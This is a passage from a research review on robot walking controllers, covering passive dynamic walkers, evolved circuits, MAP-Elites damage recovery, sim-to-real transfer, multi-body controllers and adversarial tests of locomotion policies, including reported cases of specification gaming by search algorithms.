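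Walking controllers and language models also differ in size and prior training. Frey and colleagues put today's walking controllers at under 10 million parameters, compared with billions for language models. A language model has also read a great deal of human writing, some of it about cheating, before reinforcement learning begins. Telling a language model not to exploit a test can change what it does, but researchers can give a walker that instruction only by changing its score, its body or its world.

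## Analysis of the controllers: how much of the walking they do

Reil and Husbands's network had a little over a hundred adjustable numbers, and a modern controller for a legged robot can have millions. These counts are a poor measure of how much of the walking the controller does, because the body and the ground do some of it and, in the extreme case, all of it.

### Walking without a controller

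*Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) described two-legged machines that walk down a gentle slope with no motors, sensors or computer. The idea came partly from a toy that waddles down a ramp. McGeer's test machine had stiff legs, a hinge at the hip and curved feet. McGeer started it by hand at the top of a ramp, and it settled into a steady gait after a few steps. It walked at 0.46 metres per second down a 2.5% slope, with strides about as wide as a person's.

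McGeer explained the steady speed with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls on its spokes. Each time a spoke hits the ground, the wheel loses some speed. On level ground it soon stops, but on a slope it regains energy as it descends. Let K be its energy of motion just after a spoke lands, W the energy it gains by descending one step, and c the fraction of its speed that survives an impact. Then

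next K = c² × (K + W)

If all the weight is at the hub, c is the cosine of the angle between the spokes. For spokes 34 degrees apart, which matches the machine's stride, c² is 0.68, so the wheel settles where K is about 2.1 times W. If a push adds energy, 68% of the excess remains after one step and about 2% after ten. The impacts waste energy, but they also correct the wheel's speed without any sensor.

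A two-legged walker has to swing one leg forward while the other supports the body. McGeer showed that the free leg can do this as a pendulum. In an idealised machine with large round feet, the swing takes about 65% of the pendulum's full period for short and long steps alike, so the leg arrives on time.

Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) built a machine more humanlike than earlier walkers, 85 centimetres tall with knees and swinging arms, that walked down a 3.1-degree slope on 1.3 watts of power from gravity. Coleman and Ruina (1997), in *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still*, described a two-legged toy that falls over in every standing position but walks stably, which their simulations had not predicted. Unpowered walkers cope badly with bumps and changes of slope, and they can't walk on flat ground.

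### A little power and a little control

*Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots driven by small power sources instead of gravity. The robot from Cornell University has motors and springs that extend one ankle when the other foot hits the ground. Its hip has no motor, and its knees have only latches. The robot from Delft University of Technology swings its legs with air-powered artificial muscles at the hip. The third, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has motors only in its ankles.

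The table compares the energy walkers use per unit of weight and distance. The first column includes all the energy a walker consumes, and the second includes only the mechanical work of its motors or muscles.

| Walker | Total energy | Mechanical work |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 1.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | not given | at least 0.02 |
| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Honda's Asimo, a humanoid robot | 3.2 | 1.6 |

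The figure for the Delft robot's total energy use comes from an earlier draft, *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2004), and is high because the robot uses compressed gas. A robot whose body walks well by itself can therefore still use a lot of energy. The Asimo figures are estimates based on its battery capacity and a guess at the efficiency of its motors. Asimo can also climb stairs and stand on one foot, so part of its extra energy use comes from abilities that the comparison leaves out.

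The controllers of the Cornell and Delft robots do little more than detect contact with the ground and switch motors or valves on and off once per step. According to the draft, the Delft program was about 30 lines long and the Cornell program 68, and each robot's sensors supplied about ten bits per step. Collins and colleagues suggest that steady human walking may also need only simple control, with the shape of the body determining much of the sequence of joint angles. Their robots show that walking with such simple control is possible, but not that people walk this way.

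The MIT robot learned its 35-parameter controller by reinforcement learning on the real machine. When its ankle motors are in their zero position, the robot behaves like the unpowered version, which walks down ramps. Before learning, it lost energy at every step on level ground and stopped. The learning program made small random changes to the parameters as the robot walked, measured how each change affected the next step, and kept adjusting the parameters. The robot usually had an effective controller within ten minutes, or about 600 steps, and could then start, stop, steer and walk backwards.

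Reil and Husbands's search needed up to 6,000 trials per run, and nine runs in ten failed. The tasks and methods differ too much to compare fairly, but Collins and colleagues give a convincing reason for the robot's fast learning. Its body already had a stable walk, so the controller only had to restore lost energy and steady the motion. Someone who saw only the finished robot might credit the learning program with all of the walking.

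### Controllers that only add up their inputs

Solomon, Locascio and Hartmann (2013), in *Linear reactive control for efficient 2D and 3D bipedal walking over rough terrain*, asked whether a walker on rough ground needs an internal rhythm. Their controller calculates the torque at each joint as a weighted sum:

torque = w₁ × (sensor 1) + w₂ × (sensor 2) + … + a constant

The sensors measure joint and body angles, how fast these change, and whether both feet are on the ground. The controller has no memory, so the same readings always produce the same torques.

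The main simulated body had a trunk, thighs, shanks and feet with the proportions of a 70-kilogram person, and it could not fall sideways. The ground varied in height by about 5 centimetres from step to step. An evolutionary algorithm chose the weights, scoring them by how far the body travelled before it fell or used up a fixed amount of torque. The table gives averages over 50 runs, or ten for the last version.

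| Controller | Trials ending in a fall | Mechanical work per unit of weight and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Each joint uses only its own angle and speed | 25% | 0.218 |
| Each joint uses all the sensors | 13% | 0.044 |
| Only the 15 most useful extra connections remain | 10% | 0.043 |

In the simplest version, each joint acts like a damped spring with a fixed resting angle, yet the body crossed rough ground in three trials out of four. Access to all the sensors cut energy use to a fifth. Solomon and colleagues then deleted connections at random, stopped when performance suffered, and identified the ones that survived in most runs. The trunk, the angle between the legs and the supporting ankle kept many of their connections to other joints. The knees and the swinging ankle needed none, so three of the six motors still acted as damped springs. In total, 15 of the original 78 connections between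 different joints remained.

The rhythm of this gait comes from the body and the ground. When a foot lands, the sensor readings change, which changes the torques and begins the next step. The designers helped by building in a switch that exchanges the two legs' weights whenever the legs swap roles. They also set the starting weights by hand to match reasonable springs and dampers, because evolution from random weights never got the fully connected version to walk.

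Results were weaker for a three-dimensional body, which can fall sideways. The best controllers fell in about 12% of trials on nearly flat ground and 17% on moderately rough ground. On the roughest ground used in training, more than 99% of trials ended in a fall. Solomon and colleagues did not run any of these controllers on a real robot. Their results show that stable walking doesn't require an internal rhythm, at least in simulation, but they don't show that people or other controllers walk without one.

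In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) tried similarly simple controllers on MuJoCo's standard walking bodies, including an earlier version of Gymnasium's humanoid. Each controller is a table of weights that turns sensor readings directly into torques. The search runs one trial with a small random change added to the whole table and another with the same change subtracted, then moves the table towards whichever version scored better.

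One of these tables earned the humanoid more than 11,500 points, the highest published score at the time. Staying upright for a whole trial accounts for at most 5,000 of those points. With the standard reward, the search had often produced controllers that stood still, so Mania and colleagues removed the bonus for staying upright from the training reward and restored it for the final scores.

After a million simulator steps, the tables beat four neural-network methods on three of four bodies. On the fourth, a two-legged walker, they scored 894 against about 3,500 for proximal policy optimisation. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, a network scored more than twice as much as the table after ten million steps. The networks' scores are approximate because Mania and colleagues read them off published graphs.

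They also repeated the search from 100 random starts, which few researchers did at the time. It succeeded about 70% of the time on every body except the two-legged walker, where it succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of the slower runs produced humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. A simulated humanoid can therefore develop an odd gait, or move quickly over flat ground, without a complicated controller, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that a neural network trained on it has learned anything elaborate.

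### Circuits that used their surroundings

Two electronics experiments show how hard it can be to find which parts of a system produce its behavior. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a circuit that Thompson evolved in the mid-1990s on a real chip whose cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. The search could set 1,800 bits, which determined the functions and connections of a block of 100 cells. The chip had no clock for timing the tones, and each cell passed on a signal in a few billionths of a second, around 100,000 times shorter than the tones' periods.

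The search took two to three weeks, because the program tested every circuit on the chip for about five seconds. The final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many as he could at constant values without harming performance. That left 32 cells, some of which had no connection that could affect the output. One of them did not send its own result anywhere, yet fixing that result made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson thought these cells probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

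The evolved circuit depended on physical properties of that piece of silicon that engineers normally avoid relying on, so a diagram of its connections leaves out part of the mechanism. When Thompson loaded the best circuit onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also made errors when the chip was much hotter or colder than it had been during evolution.

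In the second experiment, the missing part was outside the circuit. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, here at 25 kilohertz. The search could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches but had no capacitors, which oscillators normally use for timing. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so the score also rewarded a strong output signal, even noise, to give the search somewhere to start.

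Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits did not oscillate stably but still scored well, because they amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory that were steady enough during the two-thousandths of a second of measurement. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. This was specification gaming, because the score measured the signal at the output, so a circuit that received a wave could score as well as one that made it. The circuits did physically receive the signals, and Bird and Layzell value this as a rare case of a device acquiring a new kind of sensor that nobody had designed.

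Other circuits depended on equipment in the laboratory. Some worked only when an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to ground. Some stopped oscillating when a nearby soldering iron was unplugged. A walker's dependence on gravity and the ground is less surprising, but here too the search finds a controller that works with a particular body in a particular place, and the controller may do only part of the walking.

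### Looking for rhythms, body models and terrain estimates

Besides reflexes, a controller might produce its own rhythm, keep an estimate of the slope under its feet, or predict how its body will respond to a torque. Sometimes its wiring is enough to tell whether it generates a rhythm. Reil and Husbands's network receives no information from the body, so it must generate its own, whereas Solomon's controllers have no memory and cannot keep time by themselves. A network with both sensors and memory could generate its own rhythm or take its timing from the body, and its gait might look the same in both cases.

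*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for looking inside such a network. Researchers record the activity of its artificial neurons and train a second model to predict some fact about the world from that activity. They then alter the activity and check whether the network behaves as if the fact had changed. Researchers have used this method to recover the state of a game board from a network's activity.

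For a walking robot, the fact might be the slope of the ground. Reading the slope from the network's activity would prove little by itself, because the angle of an ankle joint already gives a good idea of it, and the network may just be passing that angle on. A fair test would also train the second model on the raw sensor readings, to check whether the network's activity adds anything. Evidence of a stored estimate would be stronger if the slope could still be read while both feet were in the air. If the controller uses the stored value, changing it should change how the robot places its next step.

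A second model trained to find slopes may also work out some of the answer itself. Richens and colleagues note that it can then be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, in the second model or in both. Results from games may not hold for walking either, because a board has a limited number of squares and pieces, whereas a running robot's contact with the ground varies continuously and changes within a fraction of a second.

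A robot may not need to store much information. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine can look again instead of remembering. The robot that Kordos and colleagues trained without a map of the ground seems to fit this argument, since it felt its way with one leg.

### When an agent must contain a model of its world

Richens and colleagues proved that sufficiently general agents must learn a world model. They use the term to mean the probability of each possible next situation, given the current situation and an action, to within a stated error. The term has other meanings too, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes video generators and learned simulators among them.

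Their proof gives the agent a choice between two ways to meet a goal. Suppose pushing a door opens it with an unknown probability p. A robot can press a left-hand button and then have the door open on at most 30 of 100 pushes, or press a right-hand button and have it open on more than 30. A competent robot presses left if p is well below 0.3 and right if p is well above it. By changing the number 30 and watching for the point at which the robot switches buttons, an observer can work out p, and so recover the model from behaviour over many goals without looking inside the robot.

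The theorem gives a limit on the error in this estimate:

error ≤ √[2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle. The agent must succeed at every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Agents that can carry out longer plans must contain more accurate models. If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. The limit is much less useful for rare events. If p is 0.001 instead, the error for 1,001 steps is at most 0.0015, so the estimate could be anywhere from zero to two and a half times the true value.

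Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a small random world with 20 situations and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the world's rules with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The conditions are demanding, and Reil and Husbands's walkers meet few of them.

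| The theorem assumes | Reil and Husbands's walkers |
|---|---|
| An agent that accepts many different goals, including sequences | One fixed score and no way to receive a goal |
| Full knowledge of the current situation | No sensors |
| A finite number of situations | Joint angles that vary continuously |
| Any situation can be reached from any other | A trial that ends when the body falls |
| At least a fixed share (1 − δ) of the best possible success on every goal tested | No measure of how well the best walker could do |

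The first difference is the most important. A controller trained only to cover distance shows which movements it uses for that purpose, but many different sets of physical rules could make the same movements best. Without other goals, the observer cannot see which movements it would use for a different purpose. McGeer's machine makes no choices, so there is nothing to extract from it.

Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem for extremely short-sighted agents, whose goals must be met by their very next action. They constructed an agent that makes the best choices for every such goal whatever the probabilities are, which means nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. A walker scored over 50 seconds is not that short-sighted, so neither theorem shows whether it needed a model of its body. It may still have learned one.

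Robots that follow a requested speed are somewhat more general, since each speed is a different goal. But a range of speeds is still far from the long either-or sequences the proof uses. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot observe everything, agents that act partly at random and less general agents. The extended theory is closer to real robots, but it still requires an agent that can pursue a variety of goals.

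Richens and colleagues argue that the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller always does the same thing in the same situation. A controller that does the same thing in every situation would fit that description, and it would be odd to call it a model. They therefore object when people cite the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it, as sometimes happens.

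Their theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's choices but, as they note, it doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan. Solomon's weights suit a body with a certain mass and leg length, so in a loose sense they contain facts about that body. The controller only multiplies and adds, and never looks these facts up.

### What a look inside can settle

In Collins and colleagues' video stills, the Cornell robot and a person walking beside it look much alike as they walk at about one step per second. The stills don't show that the robot's hip has no motor or that its controller acts once per step. A viewer also couldn't tell a network that generates a rhythm from a set of weights that responds to footfalls if both produced a steady walk on flat ground.

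Removing or disabling parts can distinguish such cases. Thompson fixed the outputs of cells, Solomon and colleagues deleted connections, and the MIT team checked that their robot could walk down a ramp with its ankles locked before they added any control. Each test showed which parts the behaviour depended on, and in what circumstances. Interpreting the results doesn't require a theory of intelligence or a view on whether walking controllers are intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block has made a well-known argument on the separate question of whether inner workings should affect judgements of intelligence.

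Examining a controller's internal workings can also show in advance why it will fail. Thompson's circuit had no clock, so its timing depended entirely on delays in the silicon, which change with temperature. Anyone who knew this could have predicted errors on a hot day that the circuit's perfect score at laboratory temperatures did not reveal.

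## Tests under changed conditions: damage, new bodies and real ground

A search fits its controller to one body, one floor and one score. Researchers can test how much the controller depends on these conditions by breaking one of the robot's legs, switching to another robot or moving from the simulator to a muddy slope. A movement that works only because it happens to suit the training conditions should then fail. If the robot finds another way to walk, some part of the system can do more than repeat a fixed movement, though it isn't always obvious which part. This matters to the dispute about intelligence because some definitions, including one by the AI researcher François Chollet, depend on how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

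### A map of 13,000 gaits

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury without having to diagnose it. The robot has 18 motors, and its controller is a simple repeating signal that moves each leg back and forth and up and down once a second. For each of these two motions, three numbers set the size, the timing and the share of the second that the joint spends in its upper position. Six numbers for each of six legs make 36 parameters, and each parameter can take 21 values, which allows about 4 × 10⁴⁷ controllers.

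Before any injury, the team built up a collection of gaits in simulation, sorted by the duty factor of each leg. The program rounded these values to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Six legs with five values each give 15,625 combinations, or cells, and the program looked for the fastest gait in every cell. It started with 400 random controllers and then repeated a short loop:

1. Pick a stored controller at random and copy it.
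2. Give each of the 36 parameters a 5% chance of changing to a random value.
3. Simulate five seconds of walking, and record the distance covered and each leg's duty factor.
4. Store the new controller in the matching cell if the cell is empty or the new gait is faster than the old one.

This algorithm, MAP-Elites, belongs to the same quality-diversity family as the search that later produced Batra and colleagues' hip-gliding humanoid. It ran for 40 million iterations, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, and filled about 13,000 cells.

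To see how much the search contributed, Cully and colleagues also drew 20 million controllers at random and sorted them in the same way. These filled about 8,600 cells, so random sampling alone finds many kinds of gait. But the random gaits averaged 0.06 metres per second, against 0.22 for those found by MAP-Elites in the same number of trials, and the fastest random gait was only about half as fast as the fastest evolved one.

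The team expected one cell to stay empty, the one in which all six feet touch the ground 0% of the time, but the search filled it. In the video, the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The feet must have touched the ground at the start, but the program ignored the first few tenths of a second of each trial to measure the settled gait. The movement doesn't obviously break a law of physics, and it met the cell's definition, so it is hard to call it specification gaming. The researchers had assumed that a walking robot has to use its feet, but they had not written that assumption into the search.

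The physical robot would probably have had trouble scoring such a gait. It measured its speed with a camera fixed on top of its body, and when the robot flipped over, the camera software could report a distance of several metres in either direction. A flip might therefore have received the best score. To prevent this, the team counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero.

### How the damaged robot found a new gait

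All the gaits in the map came from simulations of an undamaged robot on flat ground. When a leg breaks, many of the predicted speeds are wrong, and the robot has to find out which ones by trying a few gaits. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding a good option in few trials, which predicts how every option will do and updates the predictions after each test. After one test, the prediction for any other gait is roughly

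predicted speed = its simulated speed + s × (measured speed − simulated speed of the tested gait)

where s measures how similar the two gaits' duty factors are. With the settings that the team used, s is about 0.75 for two gaits that differ by 0.25 in one leg's duty factor, and about 0.06 if one leg is always on the ground in one gait and never in the other. Suppose the robot tries the fastest gait in the map and reaches 0.10 metres per second instead of 0.40.

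| Gait | Simulated speed | s | Prediction after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one tested | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A close neighbour | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| A very different gait | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

After one bad result rules out a family of similar gaits, the robot tries a very different gait, although the simulation ranked it lower. The method also gives a small bonus to gaits whose speed is still uncertain. It stops when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the best speed predicted for any gait in the map.

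Cully and colleagues tested the physical robot in six conditions. They built eight maps independently and ran the procedure five times with each map in each condition, for a total of 240 runs. The table gives the median speed in metres per second, next to the speed of a standard hand-designed gait that moves the legs in two groups of three.

| Condition | After adaptation | Hand-designed gait |
|---|---|---|
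| Undamaged | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| One leg without power | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| One leg missing | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.30 | 0.12 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed about 66 seconds and eight trials to recover. It reached the limit of 20 trials in only 2 of the 240 runs. The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline for a damaged robot because it was not designed for five legs. An engineer who knew which leg was missing could presumably write a better one, but the robot recovered without that information.

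Most of that ability was already in the map. In simulations with one leg removed, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second after 17 trials, while picking gaits from the map at random and keeping the best reached 0.21. Bayesian optimisation without the map, searching all 36 parameters directly, reached 0.04 after 17 trials and only 0.08 after 150. The 40 million simulated trials used to build the map had already narrowed the search to gaits that mostly work, and the full method then improved on random selection from them by about a quarter.

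Each gait is a fixed pattern that uses no sensor input, so a robot that steps on a stone continues exactly as before. The robot adapts only by switching gaits, using a procedure that the researchers wrote. The user decides how large a drop in speed triggers that procedure. Judged by its controller alone, the six-legged robot is no more flexible than Reil and Husbands's biped, which also had no sensors. But the system did solve a problem that nobody had prepared it for, if the test includes the map and the selection method.

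The system can only find what the map contains. Cully and colleagues applied the same method to a robotic arm that had to drop a ball into a bin, with 14 kinds of damage to its joints. It reached the bin every time in 12 cases, but only 60% and 80% of the time in the other two, because the map lacked postures that would have worked. In simulation, the walking robot with a missing leg still found fast gaits on slopes of up to 10 degrees, but it did worse and needed more trials on steeper ones.

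A recent method also chooses among controllers, but it has far fewer of them, and each responds to its sensors. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) describes six controllers for a four-legged robot. One had ordinary training, and the other five learned to do well in the worst outcomes, with the share considered ranging from 5% to 75%. The researchers tested them in eight simulated environments that differed from training, with changes such as motor commands delayed by 0.05 seconds, random pushes or altered friction. The most cautious controller scored nearly twice as much as the ordinary one when commands were delayed, but no controller was best in every environment, so the robot selects among them while it walks.

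### Getting out of the simulator

The six-legged robot tested its simulated gaits on the real floor and discarded the ones that failed. Most walking robots get no such trials, so their controllers have to work on the first attempt. *Running Across the Reality Gap* (Jakobi, 1998) described an early method for achieving this and used it to evolve a controller for a robot with eight legs and 16 motors.

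An accurate simulation of such a robot would have to model legs colliding and the belly dragging along the floor. Jakobi left these out, reasoning that a robot that walks well never does either. His minimal simulation models only the interactions that the desired behaviour needs. From trial to trial, the designer randomly varies both the features that the controller should rely on and those it should not. The features it should rely on must vary enough to cover the difference between the model and the real robot.

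The walking model for the eight-legged robot was almost absurdly simple. The speed of each side of the body was the sum of the movements of its four legs, each multiplied by a weight that shrank as the leg rose higher. If two legs moved the right way by 0.1 with a weight of 0.8, and the other two moved the wrong way by 0.1 with a weight of 0.2, the side advanced by

0.08 + 0.08 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.12

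In Jakobi's simulator, a leg in the air still pushed the robot along, which does not happen in reality. But the highest scores went to controllers that kept a leg low while it pushed and lifted it high while it returned, which is also how a real robot walks. Penalties for instability and for dragging the belly ruled out most alternatives. The simulator was wrong for nearly all movements, but the scoring led the search to the few it modelled correctly. Sims's first simulator was accurate for ordinary movements, but evolution found twitches that it modelled wrongly.

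Evolution found reliable controllers in almost every run. A simulated run took about 14 hours, and the same trials would have taken more than 11 weeks on a real robot. When Jakobi loaded the controllers onto the real robot, it walked around, turned away from objects and backed off after touching one. This result rests on what observers saw, because the robot had no sensors to record its leg movements. It is also weaker evidence for randomisation than its place in the history of the idea suggests, because this simulation needed no added random variation. The standard for success was fairly loose too. A bug in early runs applied the penalty for instability more or less at random, but the controllers evolved with it still performed satisfactorily on the real robot.

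Today's version of the recipe is domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass, motor strength and sensor noise between simulated trials. Suppose a shuffle earns 10 points at one level of friction and nothing at any other, while an ordinary step earns 6 points everywhere. The shuffle wins if every trial has that friction, but if only one in five does, it averages 2 points and the search selects the step. Randomisation therefore removes many simulator exploits without anyone having to find them first.

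Randomisation in training prepares a controller for the changes that somebody thought to include. *Bridge the Gap* (2025) describes wide randomisation as necessary for moving a controller to a real robot, but notes that most researchers disturb the robot only with sensor noise and pushes to its trunk. In its own experiments, controllers trained in simulation ran a four-legged Go2 robot on a real bridge that moves up and down. Robots can also cope with some ground that training left out. In *GPO* (2026), a Go2 walked up muddy grass and down a slippery slope, neither of which it had met in training, and quickly regained its footing after slipping. The controller had no separate recovery routine, so the same rule produced both the walking and the recovery.

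### One controller for many bodies

Randomisation can extend to the robot's body. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single controller on about 100,000 simulated robots, which a program generated with random dimensions, masses and joints. Some had two legs, some had four, and some had wheels. The controller receives no description of its body. Its memory holds roughly the last 18 seconds of sensor readings and commands, compared with a few tenths of a second for most earlier controllers.

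During training, the robot could make several attempts in a row while keeping its memory, and the reward counted all of them. A controller that uses its first fall to work out what kind of body it is moving gets more reward on the next attempt. The network's weights do not change after training, so everything the controller learns about a new body is in its memory. Cully's robot relied instead on a selection method that the researchers had written by hand.

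Liu and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on ten real robot models that were not in the training set. They used rough ground and 1,000 environments for each model. The score is the share of the distance to a goal that the robot covered.

| Controller | Average score on the ten robots |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, first attempt | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Specialist trained on that one robot | 0.99 |
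| Controller that receives the body's dimensions but remembers about 1.3 seconds | 0.78 |
| Same training with an older type of memory network | 0.37 |

The largest gain from practice was on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, from 0.87 to 0.96. The ten robots were new, but the generator could produce most of their kinds, so this mainly tests interpolation between familiar bodies.

The researchers also tested physical robots. When they locked one knee of a walking Go2, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking again after two or three seconds, though the training had included no three-legged robots. When they locked the wheels of a wheeled robot, it began to step, and when they unlocked them, it went back to rolling. A robot with its lower legs cut off first stepped on the spot, then moved along on its knees with large swings of its thighs. A robot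 standing on two legs without ankle motors fell at first but walked stably on its third attempt.

These demonstrations are some of the best evidence that a learned controller can do more than replay a gait, because the new movement appeared within seconds and without further training. But Liu and colleagues do not report how many attempts they made or how many failed. They also give two different times for the robot with the shortened legs, seven or eight seconds in one place and tens of seconds in another. Training took about 500 times the computing needed for a specialist.

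Other researchers prepare a robot for the damage they expect. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, trained a controller for a 68-kilogram four-legged robot while weakening its motors at random moments. The controller receives no signal that a motor has failed and has to infer this from recent sensor readings. It can also change how fast the robot steps. The team tested it on uneven ground in simulation, but tested the real robot only on flat ground. Adapting to a kind of fault seen in training is useful, but it is weaker evidence of flexibility than the locked knee is.

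*PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller on robots with two, three or four legs and gives it a file that lists each robot's parts, joints and masses. The controller has only about 330,000 parameters, and training took less than three days on one graphics card. The researchers counted their trials on real hardware. Each robot had to complete a 50-metre outdoor route with slopes, steps and uneven ground, without a fall or any help from the operator.

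| Body | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Four legs | 20 of 20 |
| Three legs | 20 of 20 |
| Two legs | 9 of 10 |
| Three legs, in an arrangement not used in training | 7 of 10 |

Seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The failed trials with the new arrangement happened because the robot did not lift a foot high enough and caught it on a branch or a raised edge, although it generally recovered when it slipped. In simulation, the controller also handled two new four-legged robots, one heavier and one lighter than any it had trained on. Its average speed error was 0.12 metres per second on the 70-kilogram robot and 0.25 on the 2.5-kilogram one. Oh and colleagues conclude that the controller is reliable only within the range of bodies covered in training.

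Getting up from the floor seems to transfer less easily, at least with a simpler controller. In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, Spraggett (2025) simulated seven humanoid robots between 48 and 81 centimetres tall. The controller gets no description of the body and has almost no memory. Spraggett trained it on six of the robots and tested it on the seventh, leaving out each robot in turn, with ten random starts and 100 falls per start. The controller got up 72% of the time when the unseen robot was Wolfgang, and between 17% and 42% of the time for each of the other six.

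The choice of training bodies mattered more than their number. Training on four well-chosen robots raised success on Wolfgang to 86%, and adding two more lowered it slightly. Training on three very different robots, with none in between, gave at most 16%. The 86% is probably a little high, because it is the best result from several training sets that Spraggett compared on the same unseen robot. Shared training also helped NUGUS, the tallest robot in the training set. A controller trained only on NUGUS usually failed to get it to its feet, while the shared controller succeeded 81% of the time. Training on other bodies apparently led the search to a movement it did not find on NUGUS alone.

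*Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies* (2025) reports the same limit for four-legged walking. None of the methods it compares had a consistently high success rate on the Laikago, a robot well outside the range they were trained on.

### Looking for the conditions that make a controller fail

A second search can look for a controller's weak points, whereas the tests above change the conditions without trying to make it fail. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) did this with simulated humanoids in two-player games. In one game, a runner has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The runner had learned by playing against old versions of its opponent over at least 680 million time steps. The researchers froze its controller and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the blocker only for winning.

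The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position and won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It was hardly blocking the runner at all. The researchers showed this by replacing the runner's information about its opponent's position with a constant value, which reversed the results.

| Blocker | Wins when the runner can see it | Wins when the runner cannot see it |
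|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The runner could easily have run past the body on the ground, but seeing it disrupted the runner's own movements. Odd behaviour alone did not have this effect. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of these games, and only a search found the postures that disrupted the runner. In a sumo game, where a fall loses the match at once, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but against two other opponents, adversaries trained this way did worse than normal players.

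Like Sims's towers, the new blocker succeeds under the rules of the game by falling over, and its solution was just as unplanned. The runner's failure is more informative, because a researcher who looked only at its good record against many opponents would have called it robust.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, applied the idea to a real four-legged robot, ANYmal. They first attacked a simple controller in simulation by pushing the robot with up to 100 newtons on each axis, about a fifth of its weight. In 1,000 trials with random pushes, the robot never fell. A trained attacker, which could time its pushes to the robot's movements, made it fall every time. The team also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to knock the simulated robot over with joysticks, and only three succeeded. The fastest took an average of 4 seconds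 per fall, compared with 1.4 seconds for the trained attacker.

Both results are true of the same controller. It did not fall in 1,000 random trials, so its true rate of falls under random pushes is very probably below 0.3%. That rate doesn't measure how the controller handles the worst sequence of pushes within the same limits. Training with random pushes has a similar limitation. Shi and colleagues trained a controller with random pushes of up to 100 newtons, and it withstood larger attacks than before but still fell to a trained attacker.

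They then attacked a much stronger controller, used on the robots of the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in underground environments. This time the attacker could only add errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its orientation and change the requested speed by up to 0.5 metres per second; it could not push the robot. The robot lost its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality, where the operators stopped it early to avoid damage. Neither kind of interference was enough by itself. When the orientation errors were limited to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up both in simulation and in reality.

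A real robot is unlikely to meet an opponent that chooses its sensor errors, but the errors themselves are realistic, because the team measured orientation errors of almost 3 degrees on an ordinary indoor floor. It is unknown how often such errors would form a harmful sequence by chance, though the robot's good record underground suggests that this is rare. People might have similar weak points, which would show if an attacker could disturb their sense of balance at exactly the right moments.

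Researchers have since attacked two-legged robots too. *Keep on Going* (2025) describes an attacker that can interfere only a limited amount and learns to do so at the few moments when a humanoid is most vulnerable. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) reports tests with random changes to the requested speed instead. At the highest level of this noise, a robot trained without an adversary completed only 12% of its trials, while one trained against an adversary did much better.

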